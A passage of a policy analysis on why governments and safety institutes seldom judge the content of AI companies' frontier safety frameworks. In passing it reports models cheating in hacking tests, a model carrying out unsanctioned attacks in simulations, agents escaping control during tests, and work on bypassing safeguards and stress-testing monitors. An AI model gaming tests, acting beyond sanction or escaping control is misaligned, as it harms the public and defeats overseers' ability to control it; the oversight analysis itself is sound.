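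This was mainly a coverage check. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost most of their points because they had not published a policy on capability scaling (Microsoft had only referred to OpenAI's, which was unfinished). Anthropic did well in that area because it was the only company that had published one. The reviewers sometimes commented on quality, calling Microsoft's security controls "excellent", but they relied on what the companies had written about themselves. They did not establish whether Anthropic's thresholds were set at the right level or whether its safeguards would work.

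The percentages are also easy to misread. Every practice was worth 2 points, so a company could make up for weak protection of its model weights by doing well at labelling AI-generated images. Anthropic's 82% measures how much of the government's list it had addressed.

MIRI did judge whether the policies were adequate, almost as quickly, and found that none came close. The post's main author said he would give every company an F. He had only skimmed the policies, but he believed that any technical progress towards AI smarter than people carried an unacceptable risk, so no policy for continuing that work could have passed. A minister who thinks some risk is worth taking can't judge the policies this way, and needs the biologist, the security specialist and the rest.

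Experts may also disagree about the same text. MIRI's main author at first ranked Microsoft's policy above DeepMind's, but changed his mind after Gray argued that DeepMind had considered catastrophic risks, which Microsoft never mentioned. A ministry with only one expert might have published its expert's first opinion.

The British government had what it needed for at least the coverage check. It had written the list, and it had 14 researchers, only one fewer than the outsiders. They had a testing programme to set up and may well have had no time in the week before the summit, but the results would have been just as useful in December.

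### Testing teams and policy teams

Defenders of the explanation can reply that counting a government's experts is misleading, because the experts tested models while other officials dealt with the companies' documents and drafted the ministers' statements. Someone who is good at breaking a model's safeguards may also know little about judging a risk management plan.

The United States fits this description fairly well. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model only days before the administration imposed restrictions that took the model offline in 2026, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems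 with the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of. If the government could not get its experts' advice to the people deciding about a model, probably no one was asking those experts about a company's safety framework.

This explanation fits Britain less well, because ministers there could have asked AISI for an expert opinion on Google's framework. AISI is part of the technology department, which asked for the companies' policies and answered the questions about Google. Jade Leung, one of AISI's leaders, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Some of the institute's staff had written about frameworks as well as tested models. The institute also says that it has "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development, which would help it assess the parts of a framework that outsiders cannot check.

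Many governments had neither kind of team. Few of the 27 nations whose ministers met in Seoul probably had anything like AISI, which calls itself the world's largest government team devoted to understanding AI's abilities and risks. For those countries, a lack of expertise is enough to explain why nobody reviewed the adequacy of a framework, in public or in private. It doesn't explain why they skipped the coverage check, since a small ministry could have started from the spreadsheet the Leverhulme reviewers put online, where anyone can change the scores. Perhaps governments with no frontier developer in their country saw little point in checking.

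A lack of expertise also explains much of the absence of adequacy reviews in Britain in 2023, and at the AI Office while its safety unit was recruiting without a permanent head. It explains less in the United States, where CAISI had able people but too few of them and little say in decisions. By the summer of 2025, it was largely no longer a good explanation in Britain. When Feryal Clark answered the questions about Google that July, AISI was already talking to the company about its framework, and weeks later it reported having about 90 technical staff. If she had no verdict to give, it was more likely because nobody had asked AISI for one, or because giving one was not its job.

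## Limited mandates of the safety institutes

Governments created AISI and CAISI to test models and do research, and neither body can order a company to change anything. This may be why their experts didn't review the companies' safety frameworks. On this account, a ministry that couldn't judge a framework by itself would have turned to its safety institute, which had the right people, but nobody had been given the task of reviewing frameworks.

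The limited mandates of the British and American safety institutes are well documented, but they don't easily explain why the institutes rarely evaluated the substance of companies' frameworks. An institute can publish an opinion of a framework without having the legal power to make the company rewrite it.

| What AISI might have done | What it would have needed | Whether AISI had it |
|---|---|---|
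| Publish a coverage check | The published framework and a list | Yes |
| Publish an adequacy review | The framework and, for most questions, the company's unpublished tests and reasoning | Only if the company shared them |
| Publish a compliance check | Records of tests, decisions and releases | Only if the company shared them |
| Make a company change its framework | A legal power | No |

### AISI's founding paper

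AISI's mandate comes from the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which the technology secretary presented to Parliament in November 2023. The institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three initial functions were to test advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and set up voluntary channels for companies, governments, academics and the public to share information.

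The government defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties. A company's framework is a plan rather than a system, so assessing one did not clearly count as an evaluation. But those properties included how well a system's safeguards work and whether its cybersecurity is adequate, and companies make promises about both in their frameworks.

AISI's research role gave it more room to examine the frameworks. The government wanted the institute to build tools for governing AI, including methods of verifying that a company complies with the rules of Britain or another country. A study of what a good framework contains would fit easily within that work. AISI's information-exchange role was to give other parts of government the technical support they needed to understand AI systems and respond to them, so an official drafting a minister's answer about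 Google's framework could reasonably have asked the institute for help.

The government also said that AISI "is not a regulator", would not determine regulation and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Its tests would not be pass-or-fail, and it would not declare any system safe. These limits concern power over companies or verdicts on AI systems. None would have stopped AISI from pointing out that a framework had no threshold for cyberattacks, or that a company had not explained its threshold.

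The government knew that companies had just published safety policies, and the paper referred readers to the government's list of good practices, but it didn't give AISI or anyone else the job of comparing the two. The government could not have planned for the Seoul commitments, which came six months later. But the paper said that AISI would adjust its activities within its mission, so the government could have added the frameworks to AISI's work once sixteen organisations had promised to publish them.

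### The San Francisco conference

After the Seoul summit, the UK government asked AISI to help companies write their frameworks. Its September 2024 press release, *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, announced a conference for this purpose. AISI organised the event with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and scheduled it for 21 and 22 November in the San Francisco Bay Area. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the discussions would help companies see where they could "bolster their AI safety plans".

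Attendance was by invitation only, for about 100 people. In the call for submissions, AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, the institute invited companies to present their current or draft frameworks, or parts of them, "to solicit feedback and discussion". It listed a dozen topics, and several of its questions went to the heart of an adequacy review:

- How can anyone validate and assess the adequacy of the thresholds?
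- Who should set the thresholds, and why?
- In what ways might current tests fail to identify risks?
- How can anyone assess whether safeguards are adequate and robust?

AISI asked these questions about frameworks in general. It was looking for a method and did not ask the guests whether a particular company's thresholds were any good.

DSIT, Britain's technology department, planned the event mainly for company employees working on the Seoul commitments, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. Researchers came second, and the department intended to keep the number of AISI staff low. A follow-up DSIT *Response* (2024) in October described a closed event with room for 90 and named the research groups and public bodies on the guest list, among them METR, the AI Now Institute, the EU's AI Office, the US AI Safety Institute and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.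 A company that presented a weak draft there could expect informed criticism, but probably more from researchers and competitors than from British officials.

If officials criticised a draft there, they were reviewing its content in private. AISI said it intended to publish lightly edited proceedings, including most of the submissions. These might have shown which companies presented drafts and what others thought of them. The list of posts on AISI's website, which runs to 26 October 2026, includes the call for submissions but no proceedings. Some submissions may have appeared elsewhere as papers.

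*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which appeared in September, two months before the conference, gave the organisers a way to grade the companies' frameworks. It describes a framework as covering the identification, assessment and mitigation of risks, and the governance that keeps a company to its own rules. AISI could have adapted such a rubric, used it to grade the drafts, and published the grades after the companies released their final versions.

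### Guidance for the people writing frameworks

AISI did publish advice. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), published on 5 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, summarised what companies, governments and researchers thought about how to write an effective framework. The 38-page paper describes emerging practices in risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. Its abstract presents it as an overview and a starting point for discussion, and doesn't mention rating any company.

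*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post that month by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, described the paper as an overview for developers. By their count, more than eleven frameworks were already out, so the paper came late for developers. But it could have been a useful checklist for officials to see what the frameworks covered. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had turned the government's list of practices into a score sheet in 2023, and AISI staff could have done the same with the paper.

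AISI was more interested in safety cases, the structured arguments that Google later planned to publish. In the process Buhl and colleagues described, one person writes the case and a separate team looks for flaws in it. That team either returns it with criticisms or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also return it. Buhl and colleagues thought safety cases were most useful inside companies for the time being, although companies might later share them with outsiders.

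A developer could use a safety case to show that a new model meets the commitments in its framework. This would check compliance much better than an official could from public information, but it would not test whether the framework's thresholds are appropriate. If a company has set its threshold for biological weapons too high, a sound safety case could show that a dangerous model stays below it.

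Buhl and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a robust argument that a frontier AI system is safe. A new law could not have solved this problem. Even with full access to every company's records, AISI would have struggled in early 2025 to show that a framework's measures were adequate. It could more easily have shown that a company had offered no argument for a threshold.

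By October 2026 AISI had become more willing to tell companies what they should do. That month it published a post on the technical practices it thought frontier AI developers most urgently needed, and on how it would work with industry to develop them. AISI now understands its mandate to include recommending practices to companies, so it would be odd if it could not say which companies follow them.

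### Dependence on voluntary access

AISI may have had a more practical reason for caution, because it needs the companies' cooperation to do its main job. The UK government acknowledged this in the founding paper. Companies had pledged to give the Frontier AI Taskforce priority access to their systems, but the government said only that it would "seek" the same for the new institute. AISI did get some access, and in May 2024 it reported that it had tested a frontier model before release. It has since announced voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft.

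A company that cooperates with evaluators can still withhold a great deal. For *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, spoke with people who evaluate AI models. It found that evaluators who can only observe how a system behaves have trouble telling whether it has unexpected dangerous abilities, because they don't know what data the company trained it on. They also can't tell whether the company could have prevented the problem earlier. Many of the evaluators thought that current methods suited companies better than the public or regulators.

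Someone reviewing a framework would face similar gaps in information. A company can publish a threshold but withhold the test results behind it, or the records that would show whether its executives overrode the safety team. The company could also delay handing over its next model if AISI criticised the framework, which would give AISI a reason to keep quiet even if its mandate allowed it to speak.

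But AISI has published unflattering findings about models. In February 2026 it published an automated method for bypassing the safeguards of the best-defended systems. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. It has also stress-tested the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally and published some early lessons. A company would surely be more embarrassed by these findings than by a note that its framework doesn't specify when it would halt development. If AISI was willing to risk its access by publishing them, fear of losing access is a weak explanation for its silence on frameworks.

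The comparison is imperfect. AISI decides what to publish and may have withheld its least flattering results. Companies that agree to model testing can expect some of the findings to be published, but they may not expect the testers to grade their policies too. AISI may also have felt less secure in February 2025, when the first frameworks were due and it had fewer partnerships. But it had already reported in May 2024 that even basic tricks could defeat the safeguards of several leading models. Those models were publicly available, so AISI needed no special access to test them, and it needed none to read the frameworks.

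### CAISI and the other institutes

The American mandate is narrower and gives CAISI more reason to leave company documents alone. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, complaining that officials had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out the new body's work, which falls into six tasks:

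1. Develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry to write voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for risks to national security.
3. Assess American and foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
4. Look for security flaws and hidden foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
5. Coordinate testing with other parts of the federal government.
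6. Represent American interests abroad, including by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

CAISI could arguably compare frameworks as part of its work on guidelines, but other parts of its remit discourage it. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" when testing models. Capability thresholds are mostly about abilities that models don't have yet, so an agency with this instruction would naturally test what today's models can do instead. The sixth task also gives CAISI a reason not to publish a list of weaknesses in an American company's framework, because a foreign regulator could use it to argue for stricter rules.

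CAISI's agreements with companies are also about models. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would take part in pre-release testing and AI security research. The centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST didn't mention reviewing the companies' frameworks.

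The administration barely changed CAISI's list of tasks when it renamed the center. The main difference on the current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is that "SI" has replaced "AI".

That page also includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai was one of the Seoul signatories that had published no framework. CAISI's remit includes tracking foreign competition, which gave it a reason to study the model but no particular reason to ask about the missing framework. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so CAISI could test it without Z.ai's help.

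CAISI was still publishing some findings in the summer, including a joint assessment with AISI on 23 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model trailed the leading American ones at hacking. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. The White House completed its voluntary scheme for testing frontier models that month but had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The administration is unlikely to publish comments on the companies' rules when it won't publish its own rules for testing models.

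The Associated Press compared CAISI with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISI can run comparable tests on AI models, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and it has no power to set binding standards.

The institutes of Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore belong, with their British and American counterparts, to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its joint work also concerns models. AISI (2026) reported that at a meeting in Seoul in July the members compared testing tools, discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents and marked the completion of their first guide to best practice. But the shared programme doesn't determine what each member may do at home. The EU is also a member, and its AI Office has legal powers that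 AISI and CAISI lack.

### Not empowered or not asked

Many people with no official mandate have reviewed frameworks. A team that published through the Leverhulme Centre scored six companies in 2023, and Stelling and colleagues later rated frameworks on 65 criteria. Both groups worked from public documents and had no authority to make any company respond. AISI had the same documents, more staff and better access.

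A civil servant is less free than an academic to publish an opinion, even when no rule forbids it. Staff at a government institute normally work on what their managers and ministers ask for, and the government had told AISI to test models, do research and share information. The mandate is therefore a reasonable explanation for why AISI's staff did not evaluate companies' frameworks on their own initiative. It can't explain why ministers never asked them to, or why ministers said nothing themselves.

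The technology department had no comparable limit. Its ministers make policy on AI, and they had asked the companies for their safety policies. Although AISI "is not a regulator", Michelle Donelan was free to say in 2023 which policies left out capability scaling. Feryal Clark was also free to ask AISI in 2025 for a short assessment of Google's framework and repeat its conclusions in her answer. She may have asked for an assessment and decided not to use it.

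AISI's findings do reach the companies by other routes. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how test results inform the institute's "day-to-day engagement" with companies and help them decide whether to release a model. An AISI expert who thought a company's threshold was too high could presumably say so in those meetings. But the company could ignore the advice, and nobody outside would know unless the institute published its opinion.

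The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the technology department intended to use an AI bill to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. Someone would then have had to decide whether each company had kept its commitments. But in October 2026 officials were still telling MPs that the regime was voluntary.

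The government would have needed a law to force companies to hand over their test results or rewrite their frameworks. But it could have asked AISI to read the published frameworks and report on what they left out, because AISI's mandate comes from a policy paper that its own department wrote.

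## What happened once laws required frameworks

The EU and California now have laws about AI companies' safety frameworks, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. If officials had said little about the frameworks because it wasn't their job, a law that made it their job should have changed that. So far, they have mostly used their powers to ask questions. The EU's AI Office has written to about ten leading developers about safety, and California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, but neither has published an assessment of the content of any company's framework.

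The EU is the best test of this explanation because its AI Office has nearly every power it would need to review a framework, but it has held those powers only since August 2026. California's attorney general has had his powers since January 2026, but they don't include deciding whether a framework is good enough.

| Law | Who must write a framework | Who receives it | Checks the law authorises | Start | Action so far |
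|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | AI Office | All five | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | Two rounds of questions to companies |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | The public | Publication, coverage, compliance | January 2026 | No known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The public | Publication, coverage, compliance | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
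| California's SB 1047 | Developers of the costliest models | Attorney general, with an edited copy for the public | Publication, coverage, adequacy, compliance | Never | Vetoed in September 2024 |

### What the EU requires

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause very large-scale harm. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the Commission notice in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the risks that the Commission expects providers to address, including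 loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as the biological weapons and cyberattacks that most frameworks cover.

The requirement to write a safety framework comes from the Code of Practice, not from the EU AI Act itself. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show it in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

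According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, a signatory's framework must describe the company's processes, define and justify the risk it will accept, identify who is responsible for managing that risk, and explain how the company will update the framework. The Code also directs the company to sort risks into measurable tiers, describe the safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier.

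Under the Code, a company with the hypothetical rule about biological weapons would have to define a tier for "serious help", describe the safeguards for that tier, and justify accepting the remaining risk. An official who found the justification weak could ask for a better one.

The company must give the AI Office the full framework within five business days of confirming it. The company does the confirming itself, and no EU official has to approve the document before a model goes on sale. At least once a year, the company must also assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it, and send the AI Office its findings. Officials can accept or dispute them. Before releasing a model, the company must also send the office a report explaining why it considers each of the model's risks acceptable.

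The public sees much less of this. A signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where publication would help assess or reduce the risks. Mistral, for example, signed the Code but had no public framework in METR's count. If its models are large enough for the safety duties to apply, the AI Office should have an unpublished framework from Mistral.

The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model. It can then order corrections or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) in the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor.

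So the lack of a mandate cannot explain any silence from the AI Office about the substance of frameworks after that date. If a company's framework left a serious risk unaddressed, the office could treat that as evidence that the company had violated the Act's requirement to assess and reduce its risks.

The Commission could not fine the company straight away, though. Its rules of procedure, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, cover a company's access to the file and its written observations on preliminary findings. An official might decide within a week that a framework was inadequate, but the public might not hear of it for a long time.

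### What the AI Office asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). An article on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

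More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request, but most of the requests had little to do with safety frameworks. According to *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, while about twenty received questions about copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

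Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), drawing on a Euractiv report, describes the safety questions. They concerned:

- how the company protects its models and data centres, including against theft by people or by other AI systems
- what access it gives to outside evaluators, and what it does about their recommendations
- how it monitors the use of its models after release

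The question about recommendations is a good one, because a company could keep a promise in its framework to invite outside experts and then ignore everything they told it. But none of the reported questions was about why a company set a capability threshold where it did, or when it would halt development. The full requests may have come closer to those subjects. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55 of the Act, which requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks.

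Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had already judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient when it wrote to them. This would be the closest thing to an official verdict so far, but the account is second-hand, and the disclosures may have been the companies' accounts of the summer's incidents rather than their frameworks. Officials can also find a disclosure too short without thinking the safeguards behind it are weak.

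Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. One difficulty may be that its duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The officials were still analysing the replies to the August requests.

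The second set of questions came closer to the substance of a framework. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents. If OpenAI replies that it now isolates its tests better, Commission officials will have to judge whether the new isolation is good enough. Judging OpenAI's practices in this way could easily lead them to ask whether the Preparedness Framework should have required better isolation earlier.

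At the end of November, the Commission was still gathering information. No official assessment of a named company's framework had become public. Virkkunen had said only that investigations were possible.

The EU probably reviewed the content of some companies' frameworks before enforcement began, but kept those reviews confidential. Virkkunen said the August requests did not go to every provider because her officials had already been in close dialogue with some of them, and Mätzler calls the supervision before August "very cooperative". Officials who spent months talking to companies about how to meet the Code are likely to have told some of them what was missing from their frameworks.

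### Criteria for judging a framework

Officials need a standard to measure a company's framework against before they can say it falls short. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, that provides one for part of the Code. It examines how to interpret Commitment 8, which concerns who at a company is responsible for systemic risk.

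The Code divides that responsibility into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a committee of the board might oversee the risks, and the head of research might own those that arise from training a model. A chief risk officer might support and monitor the head of research, and an internal auditor might assure the board that the arrangement works. Companies must describe the four roles in their frameworks.

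The study analyses the wording and purpose of the rule, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a detailed checklist. An official could use it to check the relevant pages of a framework in an afternoon. Several companies might have gaps to fill, since Stelling and colleagues had found that only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive responsible for risk.

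This suggests that the Commission is building criteria, though for one of the easier subjects. The checklist would work for a coverage check and a small part of an adequacy review. It could show, for example, that the person responsible for a risk also checks the work, but it would not help determine whether a company had set its threshold for biological weapons too high. The study also interprets a rule rather than reaching a decision about a particular company.

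Virkkunen told reporters that Commission officials had also sent companies guidelines on external evaluation with the August requests. She said the models had become so advanced that evaluating them was increasingly difficult and required great expertise and enough time.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies still control the criteria that matter most. Under the Code, companies are asked to justify the risk they accept, but they have room to decide what counts as an adequate justification. She gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted this as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious and probably sensible, but it reflects a preference for overestimating the model's ability rather than underestimating it, and a reader could easily take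 it for a technical detail.

She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which a company has to make such choices. Companies would state and defend each decision, and officials could compare decisions across companies. She does not want regulators to set the standards themselves, because the technology moves too fast.

The list would make reviews easier, but officials don't need to wait for it. The Code lets a company propose its own criteria but doesn't require the AI Office to accept them. The office could tell one company that its definition of acceptable risk was too loose, and the other signatories would soon learn what the office considered "adequate".

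The EU would still need to check the facts that companies report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

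### California's law and the OpenAI lawsuit

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its framework rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenues above $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

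The developer must then follow the framework it has written. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

The act makes companies' promises enforceable but doesn't set a standard for how good they must be. The attorney general can check whether a framework covers the required topics, such as the security of model weights, and whether the company follows it. But a company could set an absurdly high threshold without violating the act, as long as it described the threshold honestly and kept to it. The state's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but it has no duty to judge the frameworks.

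The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company was treating as "High" for its cyberattack abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and the company had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

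No official finding on the accusation is publicly known. To reach one, the attorney general would have had to interpret a sentence in OpenAI's framework, but he could have done so without judging whether the safeguards were any good.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted more visibly after the attack on Hugging Face. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law.

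The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

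OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit's claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

Bonta's first allegation amounts to a compliance check, although "internal policies" may mean something other than the Preparedness Framework. His second is that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, which is an unusually direct judgement for a public official. But he made it after an attack and about the company's conduct, and the quality of the framework would have made little difference to it.

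The legal basis of the suit counts against the idea that officials lacked a mandate. The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with court orders and the surrender of profits, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. So a California official could already have compared a company's public safety promises with its conduct, and sued if they differed. An attack that made headlines around the world seems to have prompted Bonta to act.

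If Bonta's account is accurate, the case also suggests that even an official with a subpoena can spend weeks without the records needed to check compliance. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with redacted copies of a few dozen external messages and material it had already published. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will keep sharing information.

### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

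New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the New York Department of Financial Services. The legislature passed a stronger version in June 2025 that also forbade developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could hardly have applied that ban without judging the developer's safeguards. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated removed it.

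Illinois' SB 315 provides for outside auditors. If they are asked only to confirm that a company followed its framework, they will check compliance without reviewing the framework's content. To judge whether the framework is adequate, they would need permission to say that it is too weak and a standard for deciding whether it is.

The White House has sought audits through a voluntary accord rather than a law. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump in September 2026, and that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors of internal controls usually check that the controls exist and that staff use them, so the audits seem more likely to test compliance than to judge whether the controls are adequate. The companies could also keep the results private.

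### Why legislators chose disclosure

California could have gone further with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required companies to write a safety protocol and undergo yearly outside audits. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The attorney general could have sued a company over an inadequate protocol, even if the company had followed it exactly.

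Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In their June 2025 report, they argued that good policy needed better evidence, and that the state could get it through disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation. They called this approach "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used their recommendations for SB 53, which Newsom signed.

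European officials had a similar reason for leaving so much to the companies. The Code acknowledges that the best methods for making these models safe are still being developed. A regulator that set fixed standards in 2025 might have required tests that were out of date a year later. Officials also could not easily approve models before release when nobody knew how to prove a model safe.

Legislators also worried about growth. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the same conflict in Britain, where the government wants to use AI to help the economy and public services while limiting its risks. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised a law on the most powerful models but had not passed one when the paper was written. The paper proposes a flexible regulator that works from principles. Such a regulator could require a company to keep a risk acceptably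 low, let it choose the means, and then judge whether they worked. This would allow adequacy reviews without a detailed rulebook.

Critics of disclosure accept that the science is immature but reply that companies release the models anyway. Under a disclosure law, someone at the company decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Swiss news agency AWP reported in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that Virkkunen herself said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Yet the Act she enforces lets the company release the model before answering questions about it.

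The better defence of disclosure is that it gives officials evidence. After reading several years of frameworks and incident reports, they should have a much clearer idea of what a good threshold looks like. But this works only if someone has the job of reading the frameworks and comparing them with what happened. The EU has given that job to the AI Office. In California, the attorney general can sue over broken promises and an emergency office collects incident reports, but the law doesn't require either of them to judge which frameworks were good.

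### How far legal power has led to content review

In the United States, the lack of a mandate still explains a good deal. Legislators in California and New York considered laws that would have required someone to judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, but both states passed weaker laws. As expected, their officials haven't published adequacy reviews. California's attorney general hasn't published a coverage check either, although the law allows him to do one.

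The EU has removed the obstacle, and its AI Office has begun with security, outside evaluation and incidents. The lack of a public verdict after four months doesn't show much, particularly since the office's small safety unit also had to deal with several escaped AI agents during that time. However, a coverage check would have taken only days, and the Code called for signatories to submit their frameworks before enforcement began. The office may have done that check and shared the results only with the companies.

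A decision under Article 55 that names a company and explains why its definition of acceptable risk is too loose would show that the mandate mattered. If the office has published no such decision by the end of 2027, with more staff and a year of replies to read, it will be hard to keep blaming the lack of a law for how rarely governments evaluate the substance of frameworks.

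## Summit diplomacy and the wish for broad participation

Before any law required safety frameworks, governments had to persuade companies to promise them, and did much of this at international summits. A summit host wants many signatures. Publicly grading the frameworks would embarrass the lowest-ranked companies and might deter others from signing next time, so a host has reason to count the signatories without evaluating their frameworks. This explanation fits the Seoul summit of May 2024 well, but it fits the Paris summit of February 2025 much less well, because the Paris hosts didn't even highlight the frameworks that companies had published on time.

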